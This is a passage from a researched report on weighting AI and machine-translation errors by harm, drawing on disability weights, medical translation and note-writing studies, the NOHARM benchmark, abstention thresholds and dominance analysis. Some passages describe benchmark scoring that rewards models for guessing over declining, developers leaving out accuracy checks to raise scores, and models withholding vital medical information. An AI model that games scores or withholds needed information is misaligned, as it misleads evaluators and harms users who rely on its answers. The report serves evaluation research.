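The most direct way to get a ratio between the severity of two errors is to ask people, for example, how many wrong publication dates would be as bad as one invented court ruling. Health researchers have long asked such questions to compare conditions as different as tooth decay and paralysis. They use *disability weights*, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

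*Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 sets of these weights. Some researchers asked people to trade better health against years of life, numbers of patients or a risk of death. These trade-off questions are demanding, so researchers often asked them about only a few conditions and had their panels place the rest between those. For the first global set, published in 1996, ten medical experts valued 483 conditions but used trade-off questions for fewer than 1% of them.

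The resulting weights varied a lot. Severe depression had a weight of 0.147 in one study and 0.83 in another, partly because the studies described the condition differently. The weights also depend on who answers. In Burkina Faso, members of the public gave diabetes a weight of 0.49 and health professionals gave it 0.34. In Zimbabwe, the public's and health professionals' rankings of conditions had a correlation of only 0.32.

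Another problem is that people may hardly react to the numbers in the question. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) asked some of their respondents in four European countries to choose between two health programs. The first had saved 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the second had saved a larger number, from 1,500 to 10,000, from a lifelong, nonfatal condition. Someone who finds the two programs equally good when the second helps 5,000 people implicitly gives the condition a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

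Raising the second number from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose the second program by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 points among the most educated. The severity of the condition also made less difference than expected. The researchers concluded that the answers were too noisy to give reliable ratios, so they took their scale from an earlier global study. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* also used a global study to set its scale.

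Answers to the MQM Council's questions about how many minor or major errors a client would accept may also be insensitive to quantity. Evaluators can test for this by giving different raters different numbers. For example, they could ask one group whether to fix one invented ruling or 10 wrong dates first, and ask another group the same question with 1,000 wrong dates. If the same share of each group would fix the ruling first, the answers can't support a weight ratio.

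### Comparing errors two at a time

People find it easier to say which of two things is worse than to say how much worse it is. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) relied on this difference in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, their work for the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. They described two people with different conditions and asked about 30,000 respondents which one was healthier, some in household surveys in five countries and others online.

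Probit regression, a statistical method, turns these choices into distances. It places two conditions far apart if 95% of people consider one healthier than the other, and close together if only 55% do. Results from the separate surveys correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

Evaluators could similarly describe two readers who each believed a different false claim and ask which reader is worse off. The answers would place errors on a scale of severity, but the scale would have no natural zero, so it wouldn't show whether one error is twice as bad as another. Salomon and colleagues had to add trade-off questions about health programs, like those in the European survey, for 30 of their 220 conditions. Evaluators who use paired comparisons would therefore need fewer trade-off questions, but still some.

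Pairwise comparisons of errors can mislead when everyone agrees on which is worse. Nearly everybody would say that an invented court ruling is worse than a wrong publication date, and that a fatal dosage error is worse than the wrong date too. These answers don't show how much worse the dosage error is than the invented ruling. Evaluators would need to compare those two directly, and include enough errors of intermediate severity for people to disagree about some of the pairs.

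Small errors in the lowest weights have a large effect on ratios. In the European survey, the lowest weight was 0.004, for mild distance vision problems and mild anemia, and the highest was 0.677, for severe multiple sclerosis. The ratio between them is about 170, but it would be about 85 if the lowest weight were 0.008. Translation schemes have the same problem because they express every weight as a number of minor errors. Haagsma and colleagues' review found that weights for mild conditions were especially likely to differ by a factor of two or more.

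Someone also has to decide who makes the comparisons. Salomon and colleagues mainly asked the general public, and they asked about health rather than overall well-being, which depends more on circumstances such as insurance. For factual errors, it would make sense to divide the work. Lawyers could estimate how often a missed deadline gets a case dismissed, and the public could judge how bad it is to lose the case, so neither group would have to guess at what the other knows better.

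### Working backward from overall ratings

If annotators mark errors and give each text an overall score, evaluators can calculate which weights best reproduce the scores. Kocmi and colleagues did this for Error Span Annotation. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried different weights for a major error. The penalty points matched the annotators' scores best when a major error counted as 4.8, close to the 5 that WMT had been using.

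This is not fully independent support for WMT's ratio, because the annotators may partly have reproduced a similar ratio they had just learned in a tutorial. They were taught to move the slider to 80 for a translation with a minor error, and to 20 or 5 for translations with a major one. A minor error therefore lost 20 points and a major one 80 or 95, a ratio of 4 or 4.75.

A scale from 0 to 100 also limits the ratio between penalties. If a minor error carries a 20-point penalty, the penalty for even the most dangerous error can be only five times as large. Evaluators could instead ask raters how much worse off the reader would be, with no upper limit on the answer, but this would still measure only the harm that raters imagine.

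### Counting what happened

Weights based on records of actual harm would depend less on opinion. An insurer might divide the total compensation it had paid for wrong filing deadlines by the number of wrong deadlines the model had given. However, this would count only money paid, so it would leave out people who lost a case but never claimed compensation.

The people who claim are not typical either. A lawyer who cites an invented ruling in court leaves a public record, but a tenant who loses a home after following bad advice may never learn that the advice was wrong. The records are least likely to include errors that nobody notices, which are also the most likely to do harm. Hospitals may have better data than most because they follow what happens to their patients.

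Past harm also reflects past precautions. If wrong doses have rarely injured anyone in a hospital, the reason may be that its pharmacists catch them, and a patient using the same chatbot at home doesn't have that protection. Serious harm is rare, so studies can miss it. If one wrong dose in 1,000 injures someone, a study of 1,000 wrong doses has a 37% chance of finding no injuries.

It would be more practical to measure the first two factors of expected loss and leave only the third to judgment. Researchers could plant errors in a chatbot's answers, show the answers to patients or pharmacists in a simulated task, and count how many people notice each error and how many of the others act on it. People may be more careful in an experiment than at home, but the results would still be better than an annotator's guess about an unknown reader.

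### When a model should stay silent

Weights based on harm would also help determine when a model should answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *w* points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × w

This is positive only if *p* is greater than w ÷ (1 + w), so to maximize its score, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds that threshold.

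| Cost of a wrong answer (w) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 25 | 96% |

The numbers 1, 5 and 25 are also MQM's default weights, but those weights only show how severe errors are relative to each other. To use them here, evaluators also have to decide how much a right answer is worth. If one right answer offsets the harm of five minor errors, *w* is 0.2 for a minor error, 1 for a major error and 5 for a critical error. The thresholds fall to 17%, 50% and 83%.

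Silence can also do harm, so it should not always score 0. A doctor can look up a dose that the chatbot won't give, but someone without a doctor may have nowhere else to get it. If silence loses *s* points, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (*w* − *s*) ÷ (1 + *w*). With *w* at 5, a 1-point penalty for silence lowers the threshold from 83% to 67%.

Another way to find a weight from the formula is to ask a pharmacist how sure a chatbot should be before it states a dose. An answer of 99% implies that a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, and 99.9% implies 999 times. Few people could say whether they meant 99% or 99.9%, so this method works best for errors that aren't extremely serious.

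OpenAI wants benchmarks to state the threshold in the question. In its proposal, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a wrong answer costs 9 points. (The paper lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI thinks the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but calls this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It argues that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is still fair if the model is told what it is. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can adjust to a given threshold, which it would need to do under any harm-based scheme. But someone still has to choose the threshold for a chatbot that advises patients, and some choices are better than others even when harm is hard to estimate.

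The later version tested four models from 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often when the stated penalty for errors was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Telling the models about the penalty still helped. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question without being told the rule and 0.18 when told. Its score rose to 0.30 when it also answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, with no rule stated and no penalty for errors, the same check lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who wanted a high score on an ordinary benchmark would therefore leave the check out.

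Users rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would harm them. The later version acknowledges this and suggests that benchmarks could test whether a model can judge an error's severity by setting penalties to suit each context without stating them to the model. Evaluators would need harm-based weights to score such a test.

### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

Most benchmarks in effect set *w* to 0, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. OpenAI reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four benchmarks. It adds that when developers also train models on such a benchmark, the rewards favor answering, whether or not the answer is correct.

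Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, set *w* to 1 in its benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the score as:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The benchmark makes one small allowance for severity. If the right answer is 24.8 and the model gives 25, the answer counts as partially correct and scores 0, the same as declining to answer. Every other wrong answer receives the same penalty. In the original results, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

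Current models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, although it has the highest share of right answers, 68%. Its score implies that it got 22% wrong. The figures for Gemini imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The same results give very different scores under other penalties:

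| Cost of a wrong answer (w) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 5 | about 36 | about −42 |
| 25 | about −55 | about −482 |

With a penalty of 5, Gemini would still score higher than a model that declined every question, but Claude would score much lower. The scores assume that the models give the same answers under every penalty. A model told that it would lose 25 points for a wrong answer would presumably decline more questions, so the table doesn't show either model's best possible score. A hospital could calculate its own scores for the health questions, with a penalty based on what its staff or patients would do with a wrong answer.

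The company also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. The word "material" sets a severity threshold, so a document with a harmless error can still get credit. But an empty document would presumably get no credit either, which again sets *w* to 0. A model therefore loses no credit by submitting a brief that may cite an invented ruling instead of submitting nothing, even though a law firm would much rather receive no brief.

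## What have evaluations that grade errors by harm found?

Few evaluations of generated text assess the possible consequences of its errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed how a model's errors could harm patients. Most evaluations that grade harm come from medicine, probably because doctors are used to judging what a mistake could do to a patient. Graders in these evaluations nearly always judged possible harm, and hardly anyone checked whether harm occurred.

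### Critical errors in translated comments

In *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, Al Sharou and Specia (2022) define critical errors as drastic changes in meaning that can mislead readers and may affect their health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or finances. They sort these errors into seven types: changes in toxicity (such as invented or missing profanity), health and safety risks, names, sentiment or negation, numbers and dates, instructions, and anything else critical. Annotators ignored all lesser errors, so the scheme has a severity threshold but no weights.

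Three translators per language each checked Chinese, Italian and Arabic machine translations of 100 English comments about Wikipedia pages. On average, they found a critical error in 28% of the Chinese translations, 31% of the Italian ones and 50% of the Arabic ones. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose half the sentences for features that confuse translation software, such as misspellings and swearing. The swearing probably explains why toxicity made up 58% of the critical errors in Chinese and about 78% in the other two languages. Errors in numbers and dates were rare because few of the sentences contained numbers or dates.

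The translators agreed well on whether a sentence had a critical error, with an average kappa between 0.71 and 0.83. In the study by Lommel and colleagues, translators who marked every MQM error reached only 0.25 to 0.34. Critical errors may be easier to agree on than minor ones, but the sample also raised agreement by mixing sentences likely to contain errors with sentences likely to be fine. The researchers suspected that two of the Chinese annotators had worked together. Agreement on the type of error was lower, between 0.42 and 0.62.

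Some of the error types don't depend on consequences. Any mistranslated name counts, whereas a wrong number counts only if it could have an unpleasant or serious result. Whether a wrong number meets that condition can be debatable. In one of the paper's examples, someone complains that a user's signature is two and a half times as long as the software allows, and the Arabic translation changes this to twice as long. The user would have to shorten the signature either way.

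### Discharge instructions in another language

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 sets of written emergency department discharge instructions through Google Translate and had translators put the results back into English. The instructions covered medicines, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring patients back. Two clinicians judged whether each sentence was accurate and, if not, whether the error was clinically nonsignificant, clinically significant or life-threatening. A third clinician settled disagreements.

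| Of 647 sentences | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 53 (8%) | 125 (19%) |
| Potentially harmful | 15 (2%) | 50 (8%) |
| Share of inaccurate sentences that were potentially harmful | 28% | 40% |

Most inaccurate sentences in both languages were harmless. But Chinese had 2.4 times as many inaccurate sentences as Spanish and 3.3 times as many potentially harmful ones, so an accuracy rate alone would understate the gap in potential harm between the two languages.

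The share of errors that were potentially harmful also varied with the topic of the sentence. In Chinese, 13 of the 21 inaccurate sentences about medication were potentially harmful, compared with 16 of the 55 that explained a diagnosis or test result. In Spanish, advice about when to return was wrong more often than advice about medication (13% of sentences versus 9%), but it was potentially harmful less often (2% versus 6%). The Spanish harm percentages are based on only two and five harmful sentences, so that reversal could be due to chance.

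One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it for now. The Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it, and the clinicians graded this error as life-threatening. The translation is fluent, so a patient would have no reason to doubt it.

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring what a reader would do. Twenty bilingual volunteers with no medical or linguistic training read translations of 20 common instructions and explained in English what each one meant. A doctor or nurse practitioner then used that explanation to grade the severity of any error. 94% of the Spanish translations kept the original meaning, but only 55% of the Armenian ones did.

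Two of the errors show why it helps to ask a reader how harmful an error could be. An Armenian translation turned advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an anti-tank missile, which nobody would follow. A Chinese translation turned a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, into a warning to stop taking soybean. A patient could follow that by avoiding soy and keep taking a dangerous amount of the drug.

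The seven languages rank in almost the same order by average severity score as by the share of translations that kept their meaning, with only Chinese and Vietnamese changing places. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter, because the average includes translations with no errors. It depends heavily on how often errors occur, so a few dangerous errors barely change it.

### A comparison with professional translators

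All these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same errors. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations of 34 sets of instructions from a children's hospital with translations by Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. Other translators, who didn't know which version was which, graded the errors in 148 short sections from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect). Grades of 1 to 3 counted as clinically impactful, which included errors that would only delay care.

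| Language | Sections: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The figures are the share of translations with at least one clinically impactful error. If they are accurate, most professional translations into Chinese could have affected a child's care. Professional translation may be worse than hospitals assume, but the graders also seem to have been strict. One example of an error that "impairs care" is a translation that says to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation, which a confused parent would probably ask about.

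The comparison between AI and professionals is more trustworthy than the error rates, because the same translator graded both versions of each text. The Spanish results depend on whether sections or whole sets of instructions are counted. The AI and the professionals each had 10 sections with clinically impactful errors, but the AI's were in eight sets of instructions and the professionals' were in four. With so few sets, the difference between eight and four is not statistically significant.

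Khoong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in 8% of Chinese sentences, compared with 52% of Chinese sections here. Sections are longer than sentences, but that can't explain the whole gap. If a section had five sentences, each with an independent 8% chance of such an error, 34% of sections would contain at least one. The software, texts, graders and definition of harm also differed, so the two figures don't show that quality declined.

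Harm grades can separate systems that have similar average scores. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four sets of instructions in three languages. The tools' average quality scores were 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5, respectively. Copilot and Google Translate each produced three translations with potentially harmful content, and ChatGPT-4 produced none.

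With 12 translations per tool and one grader per language, a gap of three to zero is weak evidence that one tool is riskier. If the two tools were equally risky, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 22% of the time. The harm grades also didn't change which tool ranked first. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues likewise found ChatGPT-4 generally more accurate than Google Translate in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, and put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less.

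### False statements and missing facts in medical notes

Software that writes up medical consultations can omit something the patient said or invent something. Moramarco and colleagues counted both kinds of error in their consultation-note study, and marked errors as critical if they could lead to legal liability. Five general practitioners each corrected 285 notes, 57 written by doctors and the rest by fairly small language models. The models' notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the doctors' notes. These averages include noncritical errors.

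The general practitioners agreed only moderately on the number of incorrect statements (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54) and less on the number of omissions (0.37). Some doctors write down everything and others record only what they consider important, so they disagree about what is missing, which is a problem if omissions cause much of the harm.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of writing notes with GPT-4, using recordings from the same set of mock consultations. It included 18 experiments with 25 notes each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise.

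| | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors as a rate | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.58% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, but the notes contained nine times as many omissions, and so 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. This is hard to see from the percentages because the hallucination rate is calculated per sentence of the note and the omission rate per sentence of the transcript. A transcript has nearly four times as many sentences, which makes the omission rate look small. However, the omission count could include some facts more than once, because a patient may take several sentences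 to mention one fact.

The rates also mix good and bad ways of writing notes. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. That experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The experiments are more informative when we compare them with each other:

| Method (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
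|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed output fields with style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Counting only major hallucinations would put the third method first, by one error. Adding major omissions puts the fourth method well ahead, with 2 major errors against 11. A difference of one hallucination is not meaningful in a sample this small. The difference in omissions is much more convincing, but many hallucination benchmarks would have missed it.

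Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best methods made fewer errors than human note-takers. But they compare only their own major errors with Moramarco and colleagues' counts of errors of every severity. When omissions of every severity are included, the third method left out 3.4 facts or sentences per note, the fourth left out 2.2, and the doctors left out 3.9. GPT-4 still looks better, but by less than Asgari and colleagues suggest, and different people counted the errors in the two studies. Asgari and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since they worked for Tortus AI and began with prompts from the company's product.

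### Radiology reports and the value of an empty answer

Researchers often grade AI-written radiology reports with automatic metrics that compare them with a radiologist's report. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that these metrics should separate clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. For example, calling a mildly enlarged heart "severely enlarged" is a significant error, while describing severe enlargement as "moderate-to-severe" is not.

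*CRIMSON* (2026) scores a generated radiology report against a reference report, weighting each finding by its clinical significance. A language model matches the findings in the two reports, and missed findings, false findings and important mistakes in detail all lower the score. A perfect report gets 1. A report that is no more informative than a template saying everything is normal gets 0. If a report's errors outweigh its correct findings, it scores below 0, and a radiologist would probably do better to edit the template instead.

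This zero point is sensible for measuring how much work a report saves, but less suitable for measuring harm. If a patient has a collapsed lung, the normal template also gets 0, even though a doctor who trusted it might send the patient home.

Weighting errors by significance changes how a metric behaves. On the RadJudge test cases about clinical significance, CRIMSON scored 3, while two older metrics, RadCliQ and GREEN, scored 2 and 0. Such cases can show that a metric distinguishes significant findings from insignificant ones, but not that its weights are proportional to harm.

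### Severe harm from medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of harm from model advice. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each. For every case, the researchers listed the tests, treatments and follow-up steps a doctor might plausibly choose, 4,249 in all.

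Three physicians graded each action from 1 to 9. Grades of 7 to 9 mean that the doctor should take the action, and grades of 1 to 3 mean that the doctor should not. The distance from the middle gives the severity of a mistake:

| Severity | Harm if a good action is left out | Harm if a bad action is recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Grade 7 | Grade 3 |
| Moderate | Grade 8 | Grade 2 |
| Severe | Grade 9 | Grade 1 |

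A language model then matches each free-text answer to the list. The physicians have already graded the harm, so the model only has to identify which actions the answer recommends. It agreed with physicians on this about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes that a panel of language models grade the harm instead of physicians. That would be cheaper for new questions, but grading harm is harder than matching answers to a list.

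In one NOHARM case, a patient with advanced cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower drip. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergist, which matched the experts' view.

The 20 language models and four specialized clinical tools in the main analysis made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. It would have had a perfect score if only false or harmful statements counted, but it had severe errors in 37% of cases.

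The omission figure has a few weaknesses. An answer commits an omission if it leaves out any important action on the list, but it commits the opposite error only if it proposes something bad. The judge was also strict about actions that an answer only implied. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The researchers acknowledge that these omissions are harmful only if a doctor treats the answer as complete.

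The 95.5% concordance that NOHARM reports among its experts is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because three grades count as concordant if they lie within two points of each other. Three physicians could grade the same action 7, 8 and 9, which mean mild, moderate and severe, and still count as agreeing. The figure shows that physicians agree on what to do, but it shows much less about whether they agree on how bad it would be not to do it. To compensate, NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three physicians graded it so, which makes the severe label more credible and probably lowers the severe rates.

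For its overall score, NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The top weight is close to MQM's 25, but the researchers chose their weights by trying many sets and taking the lowest at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models, not by estimating harm. Freitag and colleagues had chosen their weight for major translation errors in a similar way. NOHARM's severe-error rates don't depend on the weights.

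### When omissions do the damage

Other studies support the finding that counting false statements misses much of the potential harm. *The quality and safety of using generative AI* tested GPT-3.5 on turning 100 hospital discharge summaries into instructions for patients. The model introduced potentially harmful problems in 18 cases. Six of these involved hallucinations and three involved new medications, so at least half of the 18 involved neither.

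*IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm of omissions from 0 to 4, and its results vary a lot between scenarios. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 received a 4, Llama 4 a 2, and the other four models a 1. GPT-5.2 received a 0 in several other scenarios. A model's average could therefore look acceptable even if the model withheld vital information in one kind of conversation.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* concludes from 100 cases that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. This is reassuring about a typical error, but one of the 100 summaries could still be dangerous.

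Omissions are probably less prominent when the user asks for a single fact. An answer to "When is my filing deadline?" can give the wrong date, but there is little it could leave out. Most of the evidence that omissions dominate comes from tasks where a good answer must cover many things, such as a treatment plan, so it would be a mistake to apply the 80% figure to a quiz of short questions.

### Harm that somebody observed

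None of these medical studies followed patients to see whether an error hurt them. Khoong says in the UCSF Action Research Center's interview *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that studies can't yet demonstrate any effect of machine translation on the quality of care. Similarly, the tourism study by Schmidtová and colleagues estimated which errors would bring complaints but didn't count actual complaints.

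Most evidence of actual harm comes from single cases. Al Sharou and Specia cite one in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker after software translated his Arabic social media post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". Mistranslations can therefore have severe consequences, but we can't estimate from one arrest how often they lead to harm.

Moramarco and colleagues measured one actual consequence of errors, the time doctors spent correcting each note, which averaged 136 seconds for the models' notes and 97 seconds for the human ones. Correction time was more closely related to the number of omissions (a correlation of 0.77) than to the number of incorrect statements (0.54), perhaps because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one. Correction time is useful to a clinic deciding whether the software saves time, but it doesn't measure harm to patients,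 since a false allergy takes only a moment to delete but could do great harm if nobody noticed it.

In a randomized study by the NOHARM researchers, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for the benchmark's cases, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. They did better with AI than without it, but often left out good recommendations from the model. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the plans they wrote or the model's answers. Grading only the model's answer therefore can't measure the harm in a finished plan, because a doctor may fill gaps in the model's advice or leave out good parts of it.

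Khoong points out that the alternative to machine translation is often no translation. In one study she cites, only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language. A translation with a few dangerous sentences could still do less harm than a page of English that the patient can't read. To find out, researchers would have to compare what happens to patients who receive each.

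Such a study would need many patients. Suppose that 10% of patients return to the hospital even with flawless translations, that 15% of translations contain a potentially harmful error, and that one in 20 of those errors causes an extra return visit. The errors would then raise the return rate from 10% to 10.75%. Detecting that difference with the usual statistical standards would take about 26,000 patients who receive flawless translations and 26,000 who receive translations with the 15% error rate.

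## Which comparisons survive a change of weights?

Few evaluators have measured the harm that errors do, so severity weights will remain partly guesswork for some time. But in some comparisons, which simple arithmetic can identify, the same model does better under every sensible set of weights.

### What a penalty total adds up

With weights of 1, 5 and 25, every error costs at least 1 point. An error that is major or worse costs 4 points more, and a critical error costs another 20 on top of that. The usual formula therefore gives the same result as this one:

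penalty total = all errors + 4 × errors that are major or worse + 20 × critical errors

For the two invented models from the first section, the parts are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors × 1 | 111 | 59 |
| Major or worse × 4 | 44 | 76 |
| Critical × 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Penalty total | 175 | 215 |

The multipliers are the differences between successive weights, starting from zero, which gives 1, 5 − 1 and 25 − 5. A penalty total therefore adds up the error counts at the three severity thresholds, and the weights only set the proportions. Choosing a single threshold is an extreme case of choosing weights, since weights of 0, 1 and 1, for example, give the number of errors that are major or worse.

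### Dominance

One model *dominates* another if it has no more errors than the other at or above each severity threshold, and fewer for at least one threshold. If the weights rise with severity, every multiplier in the formula is positive, so the dominant model always gets the lower penalty total. The two models therefore rank the same way whether a critical error counts as much as 10 minor ones or 25.

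Neither A nor B dominates the other, since B makes fewer errors overall and A makes fewer that are major or critical. When neither model dominates, you can always choose rising weights that put either one ahead, by making one step very large and the others tiny. A comparison therefore holds under all rising weights exactly when one model dominates the other.

A dominant model can still make more errors at one severity level. Suppose one model makes 60 minor errors, 5 major and 1 critical, and another makes 50, 15 and 2. The first makes more minor errors, but it makes fewer errors in total (66 against 67), fewer that are major or worse (6 against 17), and fewer that are critical (1 against 2).

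Economists use the same idea, called first-order stochastic dominance, to compare investments. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) apply it to scores for language model outputs in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They point out that anyone who prefers better outcomes to worse ones will prefer the dominant option, however large they think the differences between outcomes are. *Conditions for the most robust multidimensional poverty comparisons using counting measures* (2012) derives similar conditions for poverty indices, which also combine counts and ordered categories.

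Some real comparisons pass this test. In the prescription study by Somil and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.2 invented less than GPT-5.6 in all three tiers, so it does better under any weights. In the EBU and BBC's news study, ChatGPT had the largest share of answers with significant inaccuracies and the largest share with any inaccuracies, so it ranks last of the four assistants however much more a significant inaccuracy counts than a minor one. The order of the other three depends on the weights. Gemini does better than Perplexity only if an answer with a significant inaccuracy counts as at least 2.8 answers with minor ones.

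Dominance also protects a model's ranking from one kind of disagreement between raters. A stricter rater reversed the order of A and B at the "major" threshold by upgrading a fifth of each model's minor errors. A dominant model can't fall behind this way if the rater upgrades the same share of both models' minor errors. The new count of major or worse errors is a weighted average of the old counts at the "minor" and "major" thresholds, and the dominant model had no more errors than the other model at either one. The dominant model could still lose its lead if a rater graded the two models by different standards.

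Apparent dominance can also be luck. If two equally good models take the same test, one will have fewer errors at all three thresholds at least about a quarter of the time. Nitsure and colleagues note that strict dominance is hard to test on a finite sample, and test an approximate version instead.

### The weight at which two models change places

If neither model has dominance, evaluators can calculate the weights at which their order flips. A makes 60 more minor errors than B, while B makes 5 more major errors and 3 more critical ones. If a minor error counts as 1 point, A therefore does better when:

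5 × major weight + 3 × critical weight > 60

With the major weight fixed at 5, this gives the tie from the first section, at a critical weight of about 11.7. The formula also shows at a glance which model does better under the weights that other schemes use:

| Scheme | Major weight | Critical weight | Left side of the formula | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto Ramos | 3 | 5 | 30 | B |
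| LISA QA Model, and MQM in 2013 | 5 | 10 | 55 | B |
| MQM default in 2024 | 5 | 25 | 100 | A |
| European Parliament | 3 | 30 | 105 | A |
| NOHARM | 8 | 24 | 112 | A |

British civil servants make a similar calculation when they compare public spending options. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) requires them to report *switching values* for their preferred option. A switching value is the value at which an assumption would stop the option from being good value for money. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project with an initial cost of £2,000,000 has a switching value of £2,582,000, so the initial cost could rise by 29% before the project's costs exceeded its benefits. Similarly, the critical weight could fall by 53% from MQM's default of 25 before A lost its lead over B.

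People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on a range. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, test rankings assuming that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. For A and B, we only need to check the extremes of the range. If everyone accepts that a major error is at least 5 times as bad as a minor one and a critical error at least 15 times, the left side of the formula is at least 70, and A does better. If some people would go as low as 3 and 10, the left side can fall to 45, and the range doesn't settle which does better.

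Many people would also accept that each step up in severity adds at least as much harm as the one before. The flattest weights that satisfy this assumption are 1, 2 and 3. In the prescription study, dominance can't rank Gemini 3.1 Pro against GPT-5.6, because Gemini invented more in total but less in the most dangerous tier. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, Gemini gets 3,730 penalty points and GPT-5.6 gets 3,761, and Gemini's lead grows if the steps get steeper. Gemini therefore scores better under any weights that satisfy the assumption, although a gap of less than 1% could easily be due to chance. The assumption doesn't settle the comparison between A and B, because B does better at 1, 2 and 3 and A does better at 1, 5 and 25.

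### The WMT rankings with other weights
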